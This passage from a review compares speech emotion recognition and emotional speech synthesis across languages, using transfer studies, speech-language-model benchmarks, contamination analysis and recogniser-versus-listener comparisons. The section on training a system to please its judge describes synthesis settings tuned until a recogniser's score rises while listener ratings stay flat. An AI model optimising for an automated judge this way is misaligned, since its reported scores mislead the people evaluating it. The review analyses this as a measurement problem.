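| Hindi | 59% | – | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Odia | 58% | 54% | – | 47% | 42% |
| English | 44% | 45% | 48% | – | 58% |
| German | 48% | 48% | 46% | 57% | – |

Scores were higher within a language family (54% to 63%, averaging 57%) than across families (41% to 48%, averaging 46%). Monisha and Sultana also found that the average features of languages in the same family were closer together, although Odia and German were closer than expected.

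The pattern is consistent, but it rests on one corpus per language. Shared grammar or sounds could explain it, and so could shared culture, since speakers of Bangla, Hindi and Odia live in neighbouring regions. Similar recording and acting practices in South Asian studios are another possible explanation.

The other transfer studies show that such differences can easily outweigh how closely two languages are related. In Phukan and colleagues' results, training on Greek gives 91.1% on German, while training on English, which is much more closely related to German, gives 79.3%. Mi and colleagues scored 85.4% on German after training on unrelated Mandarin and 52.2% after training on English. Their Mandarin corpus, ESD, consists of acted speech, as does the German one. Their English corpus was MELD, which is hard even for recognisers trained on it. The best UAR on MELD in EmoBox is 31.5% for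 seven emotions, so a recogniser probably learns little from it that would help in any language.

Training on a language from the same family may well raise accuracy by a few points, but a developer choosing training data for a new language should first look for speech of the same type, with clear labels. To measure the effect of family properly, researchers would need several corpora for each language to separate differences between languages from differences between corpora.

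### One recogniser for many languages

Joint training helped most where data were scarce. Dal Rì and colleagues' recogniser for Moroccan Arabic had a UAR of 42.6% when trained on Arabic alone and 92.7% when trained on all ten languages. Without any Arabic clips, recognisers trained on four other languages scored only 22% to 37%. The Arabic clips were therefore necessary, but there were apparently too few to fine-tune a large network alone. The other languages may have taught it the general task.

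Joint training lowered UAR on the three largest corpora, from 81.0% to 73.8% in Italian, from 80.7% to 72.8% in Mandarin and from 78.8% to 69.1% in English. The researchers had weighted the data so that small corpora counted as much as large ones, which may have reduced accuracy on the large ones. A company that replaces its English recogniser with a multilingual one could therefore narrow the gap between languages partly by making its English service worse.

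Training on more languages does not guarantee better transfer to new ones. Monisha and Sultana trained recognisers on Bangla, Hindi and Odia together and reached 84% on held-back clips in those languages. On English and German, the best result was 47%, about the same as after training on Bangla alone. Mi and colleagues found large gains from adding languages, but in their study the added languages came with very different corpora.

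### Why valence may transfer worse than arousal

Words are more useful for judging valence than arousal, and knowledge of English words is useless in most other languages.

Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretrained models use words in this way in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*. They fine-tuned seven models on MSP-Podcast to rate arousal, valence and dominance. They then had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of test clips in a neutral voice, which kept the words but removed the speaker's emotional tone. A recogniser that relied only on tone should fail completely on these recordings, but the models that had done well on valence in the original clips also did well on the synthetic ones.

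Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated the test with one of these recognisers and a different synthesiser. The scores are CCC:

| Test clips | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Same words in a neutral synthetic voice | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |

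The arousal and dominance scores fall almost to zero, while the valence score falls to about 61% of its original value. The valence figure probably underestimates what the recogniser can get from words, because the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 35%. The recogniser gained this ability from fine-tuning on emotional speech. When the researchers trained only the output layer and left the pretrained layers unchanged, the valence score on the synthetic clips was 0.015.

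They also synthesised simple sentences about air travel. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted valence was 0.40 for sentences with a negative adjective, such as "That was a dreadful flight", 0.57 with a neutral adjective and 0.69 with a positive one. Predicted arousal hardly changed. But adding a negation lowered predicted valence even in negative sentences, where it should have raised it, probably because clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings in the training data.

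These findings suggest that an English-trained recogniser should lose more accuracy on valence than on arousal when it meets a new language. Some cues in the voice may carry over, but the recogniser can no longer rely on English words such as "dreadful" to detect low valence. Consistent with this, Wagner and colleagues found that the two models pretrained on many languages were worse at valence in English than the best English-only models, and gained the most when the researchers added features from an English text model. All the models were about equally good at arousal.

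All of this evidence is in English, so the prediction about other languages is an inference. The synthetic clips show how much a recogniser can do with words alone, but words and tone often convey the same thing, so the clips don't show how much it would lose without the words. None of the transfer studies above scored arousal and valence separately. The English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcast corpora would allow a fair test of the prediction. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) uses them to study how transfer changes with the amount of training data.

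Valence may also be harder to transfer for a reason unrelated to words. Anger and happiness are both usually high in arousal and differ mainly in valence. Monisha and Sultana used only acoustic features, yet their gradient-boosted trees recognised happiness less well than anger in every transfer between the two language families. When they trained on the Germanic languages and tested on the Indo-Aryan ones, F1 was 58% for anger and 35% for happiness, compared with 83% and 78% after training on Indo-Aryan speech. In the opposite direction, however, F1 fell by about the same amount for both emotions, 21 points for anger and 23 for happiness.

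#### What this means for fixed sentences

In fixed-sentence corpora such as CREMA-D and EmoDB, actors speak the same sentences in different emotions, so training on them doesn't teach a recogniser the emotional meaning of words. Any accuracy it loses in a new language must therefore come from differences in the voices, the acting or the recording conditions. Tests between these corpora probably underestimate the loss for a recogniser trained on English podcasts and then used on spontaneous Thai speech, because it may also have learned from the words.

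By the same reasoning, a podcast-trained recogniser should judge valence less accurately on fixed sentences than on natural speech, even in English. If a researcher tested it on English podcasts and then on EmoDB's fixed German sentences, some of the drop in valence accuracy would occur because the wording gives no clue to the emotion, but the whole drop would look like an effect of German.

Scripted dialogue has the opposite problem. In parts of IEMOCAP, actors perform written scenes whose lines fit the emotion, and Wagner and colleagues warn that recognisers trained on this corpus can use the script to score too well. An inflated within-language score makes the loss in a new language look larger than it would be for people speaking freely.

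## How do general speech language models compare across languages?

Speech language models can label emotions zero-shot, so developers don't need an emotion corpus in the speakers' language. This would be especially useful for languages with few labelled recordings, such as Amharic, if the models worked equally well in every language. In tests from 2025 and 2026, their scores varied widely between languages, but at least as much between English corpora.

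### Two models on 35 corpora

The broadest test is *VoxEmo*, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026. They ran two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on clips from 35 corpora in 15 languages. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and process audio with the Whisper large v3 encoder.

Zhang and colleagues used five prompts, each listing the corpus's own emotions for the model to choose from. With the direct prompt, the model only had to name the emotion. The second prompt had it transcribe the speech first, the third had it first describe the voice, including pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses, and the fourth combined both tasks. The fifth added to the fourth an explanation of how the transcript and description supported the answer. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their replies did not vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues scored only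 the final label.

The table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on each corpus, first with the best prompt for that corpus and then after fine-tuning on it. The baseline is from EmoBox, which trained its classifiers on the same corpus.

| Language (corpus) | Emotions | Best zero-shot | Fine-tuned | EmoBox baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (TESS) | 7 | 73.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| German (EmoDB) | 7 | 70.9% | 68.0% | 92.6% |
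| English (CREMA-D) | 6 | 66.2% | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| Persian (ShEMO) | 6 | 59.4% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Amharic (ASED) | 5 | 39.0% | 84.0% | 96.7% |
| Greek (AESDD) | 5 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 84.2% |
| French (CaFE) | 7 | 37.6% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Urdu | 4 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 88.4% |
| Bengali (SUBESCO) | 7 | 32.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| Thai (THAI-SER) | 5 | 25.5% | 72.3% | – |
| Italian (Emozionalmente) | 7 | 22.3% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
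| English (MEAD) | 8 | 13.4% | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| English (EMNS) | 8 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 84.0% |

Without fine-tuning, neither model reached the baseline on any of the 30 corpora that EmoBox also covers. The shortfall in practice is probably larger, because a developer working in a new language would not know in advance which prompt works best.

Qwen2-Audio's scores on CREMA-D and EMNS are 59 points apart, although both datasets are acted English. That is more than the 39 points between Persian and Spanish (20.5%), one of the widest gaps between languages. In EMNS, one person performs lines for storytelling in games, television and graphic novels. Random guessing among its eight emotions would give a macro-F1 of about 12.5%. Qwen2-Audio scored lower, probably because it used only some of the labels, and its UAR with the same prompt was 12.5%, the same as guessing. The baseline of 84.0% shows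 that a classifier can tell the emotions apart, but the EmoBox classifiers had trained on the same person's voice.

The ranking of corpora also depends on the model. Qwen2-Audio did better than Audio Flamingo 3 on 26 of the 35 corpora, but on JL-Corpus, an English corpus with four speakers and ten emotions, it scored 14.8% and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 49.1%.

The fairest comparison of two languages in *VoxEmo* is between the podcast corpora, because their makers used similar methods. Qwen2-Audio scored 20.0% in Taiwanese Mandarin, and 20.4% and 15.4% on the two English test sets, so English had no clear advantage. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 15.4% in Mandarin, and 28.7% and 18.8% in English. According to Zhang and colleagues, English and Mandarin are the best-represented languages in Qwen2-Audio's training data, while Audio Flamingo 3 trained mostly on English. The results are consistent with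 models doing better in the languages they were trained on, but two models and two languages are too few to establish this.

### How the prompt changes the gap

The prompt affected some languages more than others, as Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 on seven of the corpora shows:

| Corpus | Direct | Transcript first | Description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, acted (CREMA-D) | 66.2% | 19.5% | 62.1% |
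| German, acted (EmoDB) | 64.6% | 36.7% | 70.9% |
| Persian, acted (ShEMO) | 43.6% | 24.9% | 59.4% |
| Greek, acted (AESDD) | 20.1% | 27.1% | 38.6% |
| English, natural (MSP-Podcast, first test set) | 12.3% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Mandarin, natural (EmotionTalk) | 19.6% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Urdu, natural | 35.5% | 19.1% | 36.0% |

With the direct prompt, scores are almost 2 points higher on CREMA-D (English) than on EmoDB (German). With a description first, EmoDB scores are 9 points higher, and with a transcript first, they are 17 points higher. A study that tried only one prompt could therefore have reported a gap in either direction, depending on the prompt.

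Asking Qwen2-Audio to describe the voice gave its best result on 13 of the 18 non-English acted corpora, but on only 3 of the 10 English ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this prompt makes the model attend to the voice, which is the only clue to emotion when the sentences are fixed. They also suggest that terms such as "loud" and "fast" apply in any language, so the description may compensate for a weaker understanding of the words. These explanations are plausible but untested, and they do not hold for every model, since the same prompt lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score on 28 of the 35 corpora compared with the direct prompt.

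Software can also measure the voice instead of leaving the description to the model. In *VowelPrompt* (February 2026), Wang, Hanna and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel and adjusted the figures for the speaker's usual voice. They turned the results into phrases such as "high pitch" and added these to the transcript for a text-only language model. They reported better results than earlier methods on five corpora, including French CaFE and German EmoDB.

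Asking for a transcript first lowered Qwen2-Audio's score on 22 of the 28 acted corpora, by as much as 47 points on CREMA-D. When actors say the same sentence in every emotion, a model that has just transcribed it may base its answer on words that don't indicate the emotion. Results on the acted English corpus eNTERFACE support this explanation, since its sentences differ between emotions and the transcript raised the score from 40.1% to 60.3%. On natural speech, where words often reveal the emotion, the transcript helped on six of seven corpora. It did not help in Urdu, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Urdu in current models' training data.

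#### How much do the models rely on words?

In October 2026, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Audio System One Model*. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model than Qwen2-Audio, only the transcripts of clips from MSP-Podcast. Its macro-F1 was 26.1%, which is 84% of the 31.1% it scored when it had the audio.

They also tested six speech language models zero-shot on 21 other corpora in 13 languages. They compared the probabilities the models gave to each possible answer instead of reading the models' replies. This avoids errors in matching replies to labels. The best model averaged 55.0% on the four corpora whose sentences reveal the emotion through their wording. The best average was 28.1% on the other 17, where predicting the emotion from a transcript is no better than guessing.

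As with recognisers trained on podcasts, a language can therefore look harder than it is simply because its only corpus uses fixed sentences.

Voices contain more information about emotion than these models use. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained a small network on the output of Whisper's audio encoder, using labelled speech in only English and Italian. It averaged 41.9% on the 17 corpora whose words don't indicate the emotion, about 1.5 times the score of the best zero-shot speech language model.

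### What did fine-tuning recover?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each corpus with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original network unchanged. These matrices amounted to less than 0.15% of each model's parameters. They changed only how the language model processed the audio encoder's output, not the encoder itself.

Fine-tuning on less than two hours of labelled speech raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 in Amharic from 39.0% to 84.0%. The encoder's output must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise emotion in Amharic, but the language model had not been using it. Fine-tuning also raised macro-F1 by 52 points on the Italian corpus Emozionalmente, 47 in Thai and 44 in Bengali. In Bengali and Persian, the fine-tuned model beat the EmoBox baseline.

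Qwen2-Audio gained almost nothing in Greek and nothing in Urdu, whose corpora have only 604 and 400 clips. The amount of data seems to explain this better than the language does. Fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio beat the baseline on 7 of the 11 comparable corpora with at least 5,000 clips, and on none of the 9 with fewer than 1,000. On EMNS, the single-speaker English corpus, which has 1,181 clips, it improved by less than 4 points. For a language with only a few hundred labelled clips, a small EmoBox-style classifier is the better choice, at least with these training settings.

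Fine-tuning also reversed which podcast corpus had the higher score. Qwen2-Audio reached 41.0% in Taiwanese Mandarin but only 29.2% on the first English test set, although the English corpus is much larger.

These scores come from training and testing in the same language. *VoxEmo* also includes tests across corpora, but its published results cover only English. After fine-tuning on MELD, the corpus based on *Friends*, Qwen2-Audio scored 86.6% on CREMA-D, compared with 66.2% zero-shot. At least part of what it learned was therefore the task itself and not the peculiarities of MELD.

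### CAMEO and the problem of familiar test data

Christop and Czajka tested four open models on CAMEO, their collection of 13 corpora in eight languages. They released it in May 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, which made little difference to Qwen2-Audio, and reported macro-F1 by language for one temperature per model:

| Language | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | SeaLLMs-Audio | Ichigo |
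|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.4% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| German | 33.4% | 28.4% | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| French | 31.5% | 30.7% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 11.6% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Russian | 24.5% | 20.9% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Spanish | 23.3% | 21.8% | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| Italian | 19.1% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Polish | 17.7% | 13.9% | 5.5% | 14.9% |

Qwen2-Audio scored highest in English and lowest in Polish, a gap of 17 points. The order differed for the other models. Ultravox did best in French, with English fifth.

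The scoring method also affects the gap. The code on CAMEO's *Open Speech Emotion Recognition Leaderboard* pools all clips in a language and calculates macro-F1 over every emotion in the pool. The English pool has at least ten emotions, since JL-Corpus alone has ten, while the Polish corpus has six. This makes the English task harder and probably reduces English's lead. When a reply resembles none of the labels, the code assigns it whichever label the program lists first, so the reply can be scored as correct by accident. *VoxEmo* always counts such replies as errors.

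Other results suggest that Qwen2-Audio's English score may be too high. Its macro-F1 was 80% on CREMA-D, 73% on RAVDESS and 54% on eNTERFACE, all English corpora that researchers have used for years. Christop and Czajka suspect that the model's training data included these clips, a problem known as contamination. Ultravox shows a similar pattern, with 79% on eNTERFACE and 58% on the French corpus Oréau.

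It is reasonable to suspect that Qwen2-Audio was trained on some of the test corpora, but this is unproven because its developers have not disclosed its training data. Its score on CREMA-D is the most suspicious, since it is higher than the 76.6% that EmoBox's classifiers reached after training on that corpus. However, Qwen2-Audio scored only 66.2% with the prompts in *VoxEmo*, so the prompt also affects the score. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data do include two of the test corpora, IEMOCAP and MELD. It beat Qwen2-Audio on both but lost to it on most of the others.

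#### How contamination can create a language gap

Suppose that a model correctly labels 40% of unfamiliar clips in any language, and 70% of clips from corpora in its training data. If its training data include CREMA-D, RAVDESS and eNTERFACE, about 74% of CAMEO's English clips are familiar. If the Polish corpus is new to the model, its accuracy in the two languages is:

English: 0.74 × 70% + 0.26 × 40% ≈ 62%
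Polish: 40%

The 22-point gap arises because the English corpora are older and more popular, and it does not reflect how well the model recognises emotion in new English or Polish speech. CREMA-D appeared in 2014, while the Polish corpus, nEMO, appeared in 2024, the same year as Qwen2-Audio. German may benefit in the same way, because researchers have had EmoDB since 2005.

Bellver-Soler and colleagues' results show that overlap between training and test corpora can have a large effect on scores. They tested emotion2vec+, an emotion classifier whose developers had fine-tuned it on 17 of the 21 test corpora. It averaged 66.7% across all 21, compared with 43.3% for the researchers' own network. On the four corpora not used to train emotion2vec+, the two models' scores were close.

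Contamination could affect comparisons of age groups too. The 5-point age gap in Qwen2-Audio's recall was also measured on CREMA-D, and a model trained on a corpus may have a smaller gap there than on new speakers.

### Newer models

The models in *VoxEmo* and CAMEO are small, and Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024. *OmniTag-LLM* (Farhadipour, Verdini and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for ten newer open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers used one acted corpus per language: IEMOCAP (English), EmoDB (German), MESD (Spanish), CaFE (French) and EMOVO (Italian). A single prompt asked each model for a transcript, the emotion, the speaker's gender, the language and any names in the speech. The table shows emotion accuracy, followed by macro-F1, for five of the models and for a version of Qwen3-Omni that the researchers fine-tuned.

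| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.1 / 24.9 | 70.1 / 55.8 | 27.0 / 24.8 | 14.4 / 12.4 | 15.3 / 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.0 / 19.3 | 22.4 / 13.5 | 26.5 / 16.9 | 26.6 / 22.0 | 18.4 / 10.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 44.8 / 15.0 | 27.1 / 17.4 | 11.3 / 5.8 | 46.5 / 35.5 | 29.6 / 21.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 56.3 / 32.7 | 51.4 / 44.1 | 16.2 / 9.0 | 40.7 / 41.9 | 21.4 / 15.4 |
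| Gemma 4 12B | 36.3 / 13.5 | 15.9 / 5.3 | 10.8 / 3.1 | 12.2 / 7.7 | 14.3 / 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni, fine-tuned | 56.2 / 29.1 | 79.4 / 56.9 | 45.6 / 35.6 | 57.7 / 56.1 | 55.1 / 51.1 |

Eight of the ten models did best in English when scored by accuracy, but only five did when scored by macro-F1, because IEMOCAP's uneven mix of emotions inflates accuracy.

In Italian, Gemma 4 12B and two other models had an accuracy of 14.3% and a macro-F1 of 3.6%, the same scores a model would get by giving all 98 clips the same label. The researchers tried only one prompt, and a simpler one might have produced better answers. Newer models were not always better. Qwen2.5-Omni was 70.1% accurate in German, but its successor, Qwen3-Omni, was only 22.4% accurate.

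Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni removed its English advantage. The model had been 28 points more accurate in English than in the other four languages on average, and afterwards it was 3 points less accurate. The German, Spanish, French and Italian training speech had no human emotion labels, so the researchers used labels from a classifier trained on English podcasts. None of the five test corpora was in the training data. Fine-tuning left the audio encoder unchanged, as in *VoxEmo*, so the original model's poor results in these languages cannot have been due to missing emotional information in the encoder's output. The German and Italian test sets have only about 100 clips each, but their gains of 57 and 37 points are too large to be chance.

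Commercial models generally outperform Qwen2-Audio but are still far from reliable. The August 2026 version of *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 280 English clips, 40 for each of seven emotions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate at 44.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. With so few clips, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. *EmoS* (2026), also from August, is a broader test of emotional intelligence in speech. Average scores were 27.2% for Qwen2-Audio, 50.6% for Qwen3-Omni, 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for GPT-4o-Audio. Humans averaged 84.8%, and guessing would give 26.4%.

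Commercial models can also understand speech in languages that Qwen2-Audio understands poorly. In *PolySpeech-100* (June 2026), a benchmark of speech understanding, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 70% and 98% on six varieties of Arabic, with Moroccan Arabic lowest, while Qwen2-Audio scored between 24% and 27%. The benchmark does not test emotion, but understanding the words should help a model judge emotion in natural Arabic speech.

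## Do systems that synthesise emotional speech show the same gaps?

Systems that synthesise emotional speech may well do better in some languages than in others, but no published test measures this gap reliably. Developers usually test a few languages, with different clips and comparison systems for each, and many score the output with an emotion recogniser. No published test directly compares results by the age of the synthetic voice or of the listener.

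### How a text-to-speech system adds emotion

A text-to-speech system turns text into audio, and many current systems can also clone a voice from a short recording. *Cross-modal Consistency Guidance for Robust Emotion Control in Auto-Regressive TTS Models* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to choose the emotion. The user can pick a label such as "happy", write an instruction such as "speak in a calm and reassuring tone", or supply a reference clip whose emotion the system copies.

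Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, tested Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 on seven emotions. They gave the system a reference clip as an example of the sound it should produce. When the reference clip had the right emotion, a recogniser assigned the intended label to 65.1% of the synthetic clips. With a neutral reference clip and a written instruction, the figure was 50.6%.

The words also influence the synthetic voice. With the neutral reference clip, accuracy was 78.3% when the text matched the requested emotion, but 40.9% when the two strongly conflicted. For real recordings, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 82.3%. A system can therefore look worse in one language simply because that language's test sentences fit the emotions less well.

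### How researchers score the result

Listeners can judge synthesised emotional speech by naming the emotion they hear or by rating a clip, often from 1 to 5. The average rating, called a mean opinion score, may measure how well the emotion fits, but often it measures only how natural the voice sounds.

A recogniser is cheaper. Researchers can count how often its label matches the requested emotion, or compare the vectors it computes for a synthetic clip and a real emotional one:

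similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and a similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. Several of the tests below use versions of emotion2vec, the model family that includes the emotion2vec+ classifier mentioned above. A third option is to ask a multimodal language model for a rating, as *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) does.

### Tests in languages without emotional training speech

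IndexTTS 2.5 was trained to express emotion using 135 hours of Chinese and English emotional speech. In the *IndexTTS 2.5 Technical Report* (Index Speech Team, 2026), its developers compared it with CosyVoice 3 in three other languages, using in-house test sets. The table shows how closely the emotion in the generated speech matched the reference clip, as measured by emotion2vec, and how natural native speakers rated the speech.

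| Language | Similarity: CosyVoice 3 | Similarity: IndexTTS 2.5 | Naturalness: CosyVoice 3 | Naturalness: IndexTTS 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.831 | 0.922 | 3.96 | 4.15 |
| Japanese | 0.844 | 0.896 | 3.52 | 3.93 |
| Arabic | – | 0.869 | – | 4.18 |

IndexTTS 2.5 has the higher similarity in both languages where a comparison exists. The Arabic result is weaker evidence because the team tested no other system and used Japanese reference clips, having no suitable Arabic ones. They cite the naturalness rating of 4.18 as a sign that the emotion carried over, but a pleasant, unemotional voice could get the same rating.

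The table can't show how much the system's similarity scores drop outside Chinese and English, because the team did not publish scores for those two languages. The system also trained on about 85,000 hours of ordinary Japanese, Spanish and Arabic speech, some of which was probably emotional even if nobody had labelled it.

On a separate benchmark with angry, happy and sad speech, IndexTTS 2.5 conveyed the right emotion in 71.3% of Chinese clips and 67.3% of English ones. CosyVoice 3 had the opposite language gap, scoring 46.7% in Chinese and 56.7% in English.

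#### From English to Brazilian Portuguese

In *Task-Vector Arithmetic for Emotional Expressivity Control in Language-Model-Based Text-to-Speech* (June 2026), Brito and Candido Junior tested their own method on Qwen3-TTS, an existing open system. Qwen3-TTS represents each speaker's voice as a vector, which they found also carries most of the emotion. When they combined the encoded sound of an angry clip with the same speaker's neutral vector, the synthetic speech came out calm.

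They therefore averaged the vectors of four English speakers' emotional clips, subtracted the average for the same speakers' neutral clips, and added the difference to a new speaker's vector:

new vector = speaker's neutral vector + strength × (average emotional vector − average neutral vector)

They tried this on two other English speakers and three Brazilian Portuguese speakers. The scores are emotion2vec similarities between the synthesised speech and real recordings of the same speaker expressing the emotion. The last column shows how similar real recordings of the same emotion are to each other.

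| Language and emotion | Unmodified system | With emotion added | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, angry | 0.539 | 0.925 | 0.957 |
| English, happy | 0.425 | 0.687 | 0.933 |
| English, sad | 0.540 | 0.761 | 0.953 |
| Portuguese, angry | 0.724 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| Portuguese, happy | 0.786 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| Portuguese, sad | 0.855 | 0.902 | 0.918 |

Whether the method works better in English or Portuguese depends on the measure. The average gain is larger in English (0.29, against 0.09 in Portuguese), but the average final score is higher in Portuguese (0.88, against 0.79 in English). The method also closes more of the gap between the unmodified system and real recordings in Portuguese (86%) than in English (65%).

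Brito and Candido Junior give two reasons for the high Portuguese starting scores. First, the neutral recordings sounded somewhat emotional, and one speaker seemed slightly tired. Second, the recogniser, trained mostly on Chinese and English, gave high similarity scores to Portuguese speech with hardly any emotion. They have not yet run a listening test, which would help distinguish between these explanations. The Portuguese results are also based on only about 6 to 14 clips for each speaker and emotion.

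### A small language and a large multilingual dataset

Luxembourgish has few resources for emotional speech synthesis, so developers may have to rely on German. In *LuxEmo*, Hosseini-Kivanani and Dowerah (2026) built a 21-hour corpus from youth programmes by the broadcaster RTL, which employs one of the two researchers. The corpus has four regular speakers and four emotions, but only 38 of its 7,562 clips are labelled angry.

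They then compared five types of system. GradTTS and XTTS treated the text as German. Toucan supports the sounds of Luxembourgish, and the last two systems, a fine-tuned Qwen3-TTS and one called kNN TTS, used the new corpus. Twenty native speakers rated the results from 1 to 5:

| System | Naturalness | Fit of the emotional tone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 4.0 (3.7–4.3) |
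| Toucan | 3.7 | 3.8 (3.5–4.1) |
| GradTTS, German | 3.7 | 3.6 (3.3–3.9) |
| XTTS, German | 3.4 | 3.4 (3.1–3.7) |
| kNN TTS | 2.3 | 2.4 (2.1–2.7) |

The two German-based systems scored lower on emotional tone than the best Luxembourgish ones, but the intervals of the top systems overlap. The systems also differ in design and training data, so language may not explain the ranking. Listeners did not rate the same systems in a better-resourced language, so the results do not measure a language gap.

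Hosseini-Kivanani and Dowerah caution that these experiments do not show that the corpus's emotion labels are accurate. A recogniser and a search for emotional words supplied the first labels, and people checked only some of them. Listeners in the test also chose the emotion they heard, but the published results do not include how often their choice matched the intended emotion.

For *E3-System* (October 2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,012 hours of emotional speech from 5,681 speakers in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German and French. The team, which includes researchers at Baidu, tested its own system. Listeners gave it 4.08 out of 5 for matching the style of a reference clip, compared with 3.90 to 4.00 for three rival systems. The margins of error are 0.11 to 0.15, so the lead may be due to chance.

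The training data covered six languages, but the synthesis test used speech from LibriTTS, an English corpus. In a separate check of the training data, 15 native speakers judged 180 clips and found that the style matched the label in 95.2% of neutral clips but only 78.7% of disgusted ones. Huang and colleagues did not break these figures down by language, so the labels could be much less accurate in Korean than in English without changing the averages much.

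### What happens when a recogniser is the judge?

Recognisers lose accuracy in unfamiliar languages, and this loss can look like a fault in the synthetic speech. In an invented example, a system conveys the requested emotion in 80% of clips in both language A and language B. The recogniser correctly labels 90% of clips that convey their emotion in A, but only 60% in B. If it never gives the requested label to a clip that fails to convey the emotion, the scores are:

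Language A: 80% × 90% = 72%
Language B: 80% × 60% = 48%

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the recogniser. Dividing each score by the recogniser's accuracy on real recordings gives the true 80%, but only if the recogniser makes the same errors on real and synthetic speech. Few developers publish that accuracy. Peng and colleagues report 85.6% for their test set, so even a perfect imitation of a human speaker would probably score below 100%.

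A weak recogniser can also hide a gap. If it gives high similarity scores to almost any Portuguese speech, a flat synthetic voice will score nearly as well as an expressive one.

#### Recognisers and listeners can disagree about language gaps

*TED-TTS* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in English and Chinese using both an emotion recogniser and human listeners. The paper's own method, also called TED-TTS, modifies IndexTTS 2, the predecessor of IndexTTS 2.5, so that the emotion can change within a sentence. The table shows the results for speech generated from written emotion descriptions. The recogniser, a fine-tuned version of emotion2vec, classified the speech as one of five emotions, and the listeners rated how well the emotion matched the description from 1 to 5.

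| System | Recogniser: English | Recogniser: Chinese | Listeners: English | Listeners: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 30.3% | 22.2% | 2.53 | 2.84 |
| IndexTTS 2 | 52.5% | 70.2% | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| TED-TTS | 43.3% | 53.1% | 3.64 | 3.84 |

CosyVoice 2 scored 8 points higher in English than in Chinese on the recogniser's labels, but listeners rated it slightly higher in Chinese. IndexTTS 2 scored 18 points higher in Chinese on the recogniser's labels, while its listener ratings differed by only 0.14 between the languages, well within the margin of error. IndexTTS 2 had the highest recogniser scores in both languages, but TED-TTS had the highest listener ratings.

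The pattern is similar when the systems copy emotion from reference clips. Averaged over six systems, emotion2vec similarity was 0.84 in English and 0.79 in Chinese, but listeners' average ratings were almost identical (3.57 and 3.56). A small gap could have gone undetected with 15 listeners, but the lower emotion2vec scores in Chinese are still poor evidence that the synthetic emotion was worse.

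A score from software in one language is also hard to compare with a score from listeners in another, because the two methods can give different results for the same system. *EmoFI-TTS* (Jeon, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own system produced the right emotional intensity 64.4% of the time by an automatic measure and 75.2% according to listeners.

#### Training a system to please its judge

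The problem gets worse when developers also use recognisers to build or tune a system. Huang and colleagues used several recognisers to label the speech for E3-System and kept only clips labelled with high confidence. They then used one of those recognisers' internal features to score how well the synthetic speech matched the reference style. If that recogniser mistakes fast Korean speech for anger, the system may learn the same mistake and receive a good score for it. The filter may also remove more speech from languages or age groups that recognisers handle badly.

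Peng and colleagues' results show that a recogniser's score can rise considerably without a benefit that listeners notice. They developed a way to strengthen the requested emotion in CosyVoice 2 and chose its settings partly by recogniser accuracy. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.8%, but listeners' ratings of emotional similarity barely changed, from 3.44 to 3.43. The listeners heard only 14 samples, so they could have missed a modest improvement. A later version, which trained CosyVoice 2 itself to produce the effect, raised their rating to 3.67.

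A language model is not necessarily a better judge. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave real recordings an average of 65.4 out of 100 for expressiveness, naturalness and quality. It gave clips from Qwen3-TTS's built-in voices an average of 80.9, although the recogniser detected the intended emotion in only 50.0% of them.

### Do older and younger synthetic voices convey emotion equally well?

Researchers could test for an age gap by having one system say the same sentences with the same emotions in the voices of a child, a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old, then asking listeners to name the emotion. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

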